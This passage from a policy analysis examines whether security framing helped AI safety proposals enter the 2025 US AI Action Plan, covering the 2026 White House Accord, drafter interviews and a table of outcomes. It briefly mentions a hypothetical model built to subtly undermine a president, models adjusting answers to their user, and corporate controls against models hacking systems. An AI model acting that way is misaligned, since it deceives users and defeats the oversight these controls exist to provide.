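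According to index.vn's *Americans for Responsible Innovation urges US to vet AI models*, the group wanted CAISI to lead the writing of mandatory requirements and Congress to create an enforcement office in the Commerce Department. The rules would cover, among others, companies that spend at least $100 million a year on computing power to train frontier models. That summer, a bipartisan bill raised the possibility of the government shutting down dangerous AI systems, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* (2026).

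The administration chose a voluntary route. On 29 September 2026, Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), from a conservative news site, quotes its terms. Each company agreed to four measures:

- internal controls that monitor "the capabilities and alignment of its models" and prevent them from hacking or accessing technical systems in unintended ways;
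- an internal team to check that these controls work and fix any problems;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator to assess the controls;
- an independent committee of the board to oversee the work and receive reports from the internal team and outside auditors.

Here the president endorsed "alignment" in the sense safety researchers use, 14 months after the Plan had used the word only in other senses. The commitment about hacking also covers a model that acts without a human enemy directing it.

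The third measure resembles the Center for AI Policy's request for outside audits, but the Center wanted the audits to inform security agencies. Under the accord, the auditor reports to the company's own board, and none of the four measures requires a company to show the results to the government or the public. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the document does not name a common auditor or set a single testing method. Instead, the companies will meet to develop standards and best practices. A company could choose a lenient auditor and an easy test and still claim to have complied.

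The accord also has no legal force. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that Trump called it "morally binding", but it created no new regulatory requirements. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them. A company that broke its promise would mainly risk embarrassment and the president's displeasure, though critics could at least hold it to its public commitment.

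Five days later, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" of senior officials to coordinate federal policy. According to the law firm Crowell & Moring's summary, *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), the force will consult companies, public interest groups and religious organizations, and report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days. It could also consider whether to make the accord's steps legally binding. The signatories left that open, writing that as the technology develops, "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations".

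## How much the reframing explains

The Plan included several safety proposals that respondents had tied to national security or American leadership, but that doesn't show that the wording helped. The reframing hypothesis holds that the White House adopted these proposals because of that framing, and would have left some of them out if it had heard only arguments about catastrophe.

If reframing proposals around security helped get them adopted, reframed proposals should have done better than equally demanding ones justified by catastrophic risk, and the Plan's drafters should report that the security argument persuaded them. Well-reframed proposals that failed would count against the hypothesis, as would evidence that the drafters wanted the same things before they read any submissions.

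Four other explanations predict much the same successes. Most of the adopted measures were already federal policy, and developers also wanted many of them. The measures cost AI companies little and imposed no duties on them. The drafters may already have agreed with the measures. These explanations can all be partly true, since an official who already believes in testing models will recommend it more readily if companies don't object.

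### What the drafters said

Dean Ball, a conservative who writes about AI policy, was the Plan's main staff writer. He joined OSTP in mid-April 2025, a month after submissions closed, and left in August, according to MeriTalk. The podcast 80,000 Hours introduced him as very skeptical of most proposals for governing AI, but said he takes seriously the possibility that AI will upend society.

In *How to Write the AI Action Plan*, a Statecraft interview he gave after leaving the White House, Ball said he had done most of his research for the Plan before he joined. By late April, roughly two weeks after he arrived, the draft was about 75% similar to the final version.

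The submissions were available by then, and Ball read many of them. He told Statecraft that some were extremely useful, citing data center power as an example. In *Navigating AI Policy* (Frazier, Rozenshtein and Ball, 2025), a podcast recorded on his last day, he said officials had turned down many great ideas from the comments to keep the Plan short and focused. He also met hundreds of people, perhaps more than a thousand, while preparing it, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean W. Ball on America's AI Action Plan*. A safety group could therefore have influenced him in a meeting as easily as through its submission.

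Ball had his own reasons for caring about interpretability. He told The Cognitive Revolution that when he asked OpenAI's o3 a question, the model was aware that it was talking to someone who had worked on AI policy at the White House. How that affected its answers was not well understood, and he thought the armed forces would need to understand it. He also came to the subject through conservative complaints about biased AI. In his conversation with Frazier and colleagues, he imagined a future model programmed to undermine a president so subtly that nobody would notice. The government would then have a clear interest in knowing what happens inside the models it buys.

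These are security arguments, but they are close to what safety researchers worry about. Ball could connect the two concerns without a think tank's help. He had argued publicly after the 2024 election that the Trump administration could take AI safety seriously, and he still thought so after he left.

Michael Kratsios, the director of OSTP, was also willing to discuss catastrophic risk directly. A week after the Plan came out, he was asked about its passages on weapons and biosecurity in CSIS's *Unpacking the White House AI Action Plan with OSTP Director Michael Kratsios* (2025). He called evaluating such risks a very important federal responsibility and used the term "existential risk" himself. He said it was "one important point" in the Plan but "not front and center", and he objected to letting it drive the whole policy, which he accused the Biden administration of doing. This counts against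 the idea that safety proposals had to be disguised for him to accept them. It fits better with a weaker hypothesis, that officials would accept work on catastrophic risk as long as it was one part of a policy about American leadership.

The word "safety" was a bigger problem. Ball told Frazier and colleagues that the Biden administration had often seemed to treat people worried about catastrophe as "useful idiots" for others who wanted to build a political agenda into AI. In his account, concern about biological weapons came with concern that a model might misgender someone. Kratsios complained to his CSIS audience that nobody could say what the AI Safety Institute meant by "safety", and he preferred to describe its successor's work as measurement science. Respondents who avoided the word were probably wise to do so, whatever arguments they used instead.

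The clearest account of deliberate reframing comes from Dean Ball, who worked on the Plan at the White House. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*, recorded about eleven months after the Plan came out, Ball said he had written it both for Washington as it was in 2025 and for the same officials a little later, when they were more convinced that very powerful AI was coming. He hoped they would then reread the Plan and understand it differently. As an example, he mentioned a passage about the military taking over the country's data centers in a crisis, written in language so mundane that few readers noticed it.

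If Ball was willing to reframe proposals himself, the wording of the submissions mattered less to him, because he could take a sound idea from an alarming document and rewrite it. Reframing may still have helped the Plan get through the White House.

Ball also limited how many people could object. Federal agencies mostly saw only the parts that concerned them until just before publication, because he feared that a wider review would kill good ideas. Other White House offices saw the whole draft about a month in advance, so he still needed language they could accept. Talk of American leadership may have been most useful there. Ball told Frazier and colleagues that politicians in both parties fall back on competition with China because they can't agree on anything else.

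### Why some requests had little chance

Ball gave two reasons for saying so little about AI governance in the Plan. Few people in the administration were open to it at the time. He also thought much of it should come from Congress, and the Plan covered only what the executive branch could do. He had told Statecraft that agencies were meant to act within their existing legal powers and budgets.

The need for legislation explains several proposals' failure better than their wording does. Compulsory audits of every frontier developer and ControlAI's licensing system would probably both have required a law. For the same reason, the Plan could not give OpenAI and Google the federal override of state AI laws they wanted, although the president supported it. Kratsios told his CSIS audience that the Plan's own measures on state laws were "pretty niche" and that the real solution required Congress.

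Ball's support for an idea did not guarantee it a place in the Plan either. Nathan Labenz, host of The Cognitive Revolution, said Ball had favored or championed mandatory publication of safety plans and protection for whistleblowers, neither of which is in the Plan. But Ball has said that nothing he cared about deeply and pushed for was left out, so he may have judged these ideas hopeless and not pushed for them.

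### Reframed proposals that failed

Good wording was not enough to get requests adopted. Anthropic presented its whole submission in terms of security and prosperity. Of the 18 requests on testing, company security and chips graded in earlier sections, the White House adopted four in substance, one in a weaker form and four for a different purpose. It left out the other nine. Dividing the requests differently would change the count, but probably not enough to make reframing look reliable.

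The request to control the H20 chip failed even though Anthropic and two think tanks made a detailed security case. Appealing to American leadership could not settle the dispute, because opponents of the control appealed to it too. Ball told Statecraft that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, argued that China should depend on American chips, because otherwise it would build an industry that could flood the market and defeat American companies. Ball considered this a reasonable strategy if officials set clear limits on what China could buy.

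The Center for AI Policy called its compulsory audits a national security measure, but they would also have placed a heavy burden on developers. A request from Americans for Responsible Innovation is a better test of how much the security framing mattered. The group asked for weapons safeguards in federal contracts, which were squarely about security and needed no new law, but the Plan doesn't include them.

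Ball has explained one such failure. The Institute for Progress proposed giving AI companies faster permits, partly by using federal land, in return for security commitments. Ball told Statecraft, whose interviewer works at the institute, that he was more comfortable with this plan than with others for federal land. But he didn't think a shortage of land was holding companies back, thought the government would make a poor landlord, and worried that later officials could write whatever they liked into the leases. So he gave federal land less prominence. He objected to the policy itself, and more patriotic language would not have changed that.

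The proposal had a small success in September 2025, when the Department of Energy invited bids for AI data centers at Idaho National Laboratory and required bidders to include a security plan.

### The same request in two languages

A fair test of the reframing would present the same proposal to officials twice, once as a security measure and once as protection against catastrophe, and compare the results. The consultation doesn't allow that comparison, because the White House read both versions and produced a single text.

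Among the modest requests, the closest match is between Anthropic's and METR's requests for help with company security. Anthropic cited the risk of theft, while METR cited, in part, the risk of AI systems with goals of their own. The Plan partly grants both requests. METR's frankness did not visibly hurt its request, but arguments from Anthropic and others may be the reason the Plan included such help.

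Of the groups that made demanding requests, the Future of Life Institute presented its moratorium as a defense of presidential authority, while ControlAI warned that everyone could die. The White House adopted neither the moratorium nor ControlAI's licenses. In both pairs, the result matched how much each group requested more closely than how it worded the request. But nobody knows how officials would have treated METR's ideas if every respondent had argued as METR did.

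### Energy and federal adoption as a baseline

Anthropic also asked for faster permits for data centers and power, and for more use of AI by federal agencies. These requests have little to do with safety, and the administration already wanted both changes. They therefore show how a well-placed company's proposals fared when the White House didn't need persuading.

They did very well. In its statement on the day of the Plan, Anthropic listed four close matches on federal adoption:

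- directing the White House budget office to deal with shortages of resources, limits on purchasing and other obstacles;
- asking the public which federal regulations impede AI;
- updating purchasing standards that keep agencies from using AI;
- promoting AI in defense through work with private companies.

The White House also adopted faster permitting, but not Anthropic's target for new power. Anthropic chose these examples after seeing the Plan, so they make its record look somewhat better than a full count would.

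Anthropic also used security language in its energy requests, warning that a power shortage could push American developers overseas and expose sensitive technology to adversaries. Its requests on energy and adoption did better than most of its safety requests, even though it made both to the same officials in similar language. The difference must come mainly from what Anthropic was asking for.

### The cases side by side

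The table lists 14 proposals from this and earlier sections. "Earlier policy" means that the federal government had a similar policy in March 2025 or shortly before. "Burden" means the burden on AI and chip companies.

| Proposal | Wording | Earlier policy | Industry support | Burden | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability research led by DARPA | Leadership and trust | Yes | Some | None | Adopted in substance |
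| A government office to test models | Security and leadership | Yes | Strong | Low | Adopted in substance |
| Tests for deception in American models | Trust and reliability | Partly | Unclear | Low | Absent |
| DNA screening as a condition of research funding | Security and trade | Yes | Strong among leading DNA suppliers | None | Adopted in substance |
| Intelligence on foreign AI projects | Security | Partly | Some | None | Adopted in substance |
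| Help with company security (METR) | Catastrophe | Yes | Strong | Low | Adopted partly for a different purpose |
| Faster security clearances | Security | Unclear | Strong | None | Absent |
| Weapons safeguards in federal contracts | Security | No | Unclear | Moderate | Absent |
| Controls on the H20 | Security | No | Divided | High | Absent |
| Compulsory outside audits | Security and loss of control | No | Little | High | Absent |
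| Moratorium on AI that could escape control | Presidential authority | No | None apparent | Very high | Absent |
| Licenses for training large models | Catastrophe | No | None apparent | Very high | Absent |
| Faster permits for data centers and power | Leadership and security | Partly | Strong | None | Adopted in substance |
| More federal use of AI | Leadership | Partly | Strong | None | Adopted in substance |

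Every proposal that the White House adopted in substance built on some earlier policy, had some industry support and placed little or no burden on AI companies. All of them also had the right wording, so it is impossible to tell from the successes which of these factors mattered. The failures are a little more informative, because the four most burdensome proposals are all absent from the Plan even though three of them used security or patriotic language.

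But the Plan did not adopt every proposal that put little burden on companies. It leaves out faster clearances, which would have placed no burden on companies and which both Anthropic and OpenAI requested on security grounds. Ball wanted the Plan to be brief, and that may be the whole explanation, since someone drafting 28 pages will drop some sensible ideas just to save space.

Fourteen cases are far too few to separate five overlapping causes, especially when one small group of officials decided them all. Isolating the effect of the reframing would require a proposal that was new, cheap and popular with industry, but that everyone defended only by talking about catastrophe. The table contains no such proposal. Just Security found that respondents of many kinds wrote about American leadership, so there was little variation in language to study.

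Reframing seems to have had a modest effect. It probably helped respondents avoid a label that officials disliked, and it gave the drafters acceptable reasons for measures they were already inclined to adopt. It doesn't seem to have persuaded the White House to accept any burdensome proposal that it would otherwise have opposed.

### Claims of credit and doubts

Anthropic claims that many of the Plan's recommendations reflect its submission, and they do resemble it, especially on energy and adoption. The claim is less convincing if it means that Anthropic influenced the Plan, because the administration needed the least persuading on those subjects.

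The Federation of American Scientists claimed more specific matches. It said the Plan's toolbox for agencies buying AI closely mirrors one it had recommended, and that the proposals for scientific datasets and materials discovery echo its work. Its strongest example is the *focused research organization*, a team set up to solve one well-defined scientific problem that needs coordination but won't quickly turn a profit. The group first published on the idea in 2020 and believes the Plan is the federal government's first explicit endorsement of it. The Plan's support for such an unusual model is better evidence of influence than a general call for research would be. But the group had promoted the model for five years, so its March submission may have added little, and the model isn't a safety proposal.

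Americans for Responsible Innovation described many of the Plan's provisions as part of an emerging bipartisan consensus. This supports the view that they came from earlier policy, since measures that both parties accept need less reframing. The group's comparison of the Plan's evaluations to Food and Drug Administration approvals was too generous, because the agency can keep a drug off the market and the Plan gives nobody similar power over a model. The group warned that exporting H20 chips could help China deploy advanced AI more widely.

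Some people who worry about AI risk were pleasantly surprised by the Plan. Labenz, who had not voted for Trump, said on The Cognitive Revolution that many people who expected to hate it had praised it, including Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser. Labenz thought it broadly favored faster AI development, but liked its attention to evaluations and interpretability. Low expectations surely account for some of the praise. Ball had expected some critics to say the Plan put too much emphasis on risk and others to say it put too little. He told Statecraft that the good reception gave the Plan prestige inside the administration and made officials more eager to carry it out.

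Considerable evidence supports a harsher reading, that the White House wrote the Plan for the AI industry. Companies got faster permits, more government customers, federal pressure on states with strict laws, and a review of consumer protection cases, while taking on almost no duties. The Federation of American Scientists objected that the vague standard for withholding money from states would let the administration block state rules at its discretion. It also criticized the instruction to remove diversity, equity and inclusion from federal risk guidance, because biased AI can harm people in housing, hiring and health care.

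But the industry didn't get everything it wanted, and companies faced a new, poorly defined requirement that AI models sold to the government be free of "ideological bias." A plan that served industry could also include useful safety research, since developers had no reason to oppose that research. This is roughly what the rival explanations would predict.

### Who directs the work

The argument that gets a program approved can also influence who runs it and what they study. Interpretability research for the armed forces may favor military problems, though Ball's example of a model that adjusts to its user suggests that some of those problems matter to everyone. The argument's effect on testing has been more worrying.

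In 2026, Trump signed an executive order on cyber risks that created a voluntary program for testing models 30 days before release. Ball told The Cognitive Revolution that most of the program's details would be classified and that intelligence agencies, in practice mainly the National Security Agency, would run it. He feared that officials would use secret standards to test models the public didn't know existed. He also feared that a small group with little knowledge of AI would then make decisions that outside researchers and Congress could have improved.

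He also criticized the export controls the administration imposed on frontier models that year with about 90 minutes' notice. Foreign officials had told him they feared the United States would one day cut off their access, and he had tried to reassure them.

It would be unfair to blame the March 2025 submissions for security agencies taking over testing and keeping the results secret. Models had become much better at hacking, which is a real security problem however anyone describes it, and the intelligence agencies have expertise that CAISI lacks. But respondents who had argued for testing only as a security measure were in a weak position to object. Those who had also argued for public evaluations, as the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy did, could at least object on principle.

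Secrecy also makes it harder to judge what the Plan achieved. Ball estimated that agencies had carried out 30% to 40% of it after eleven months, but said that only someone with a security clearance could see all of that work.
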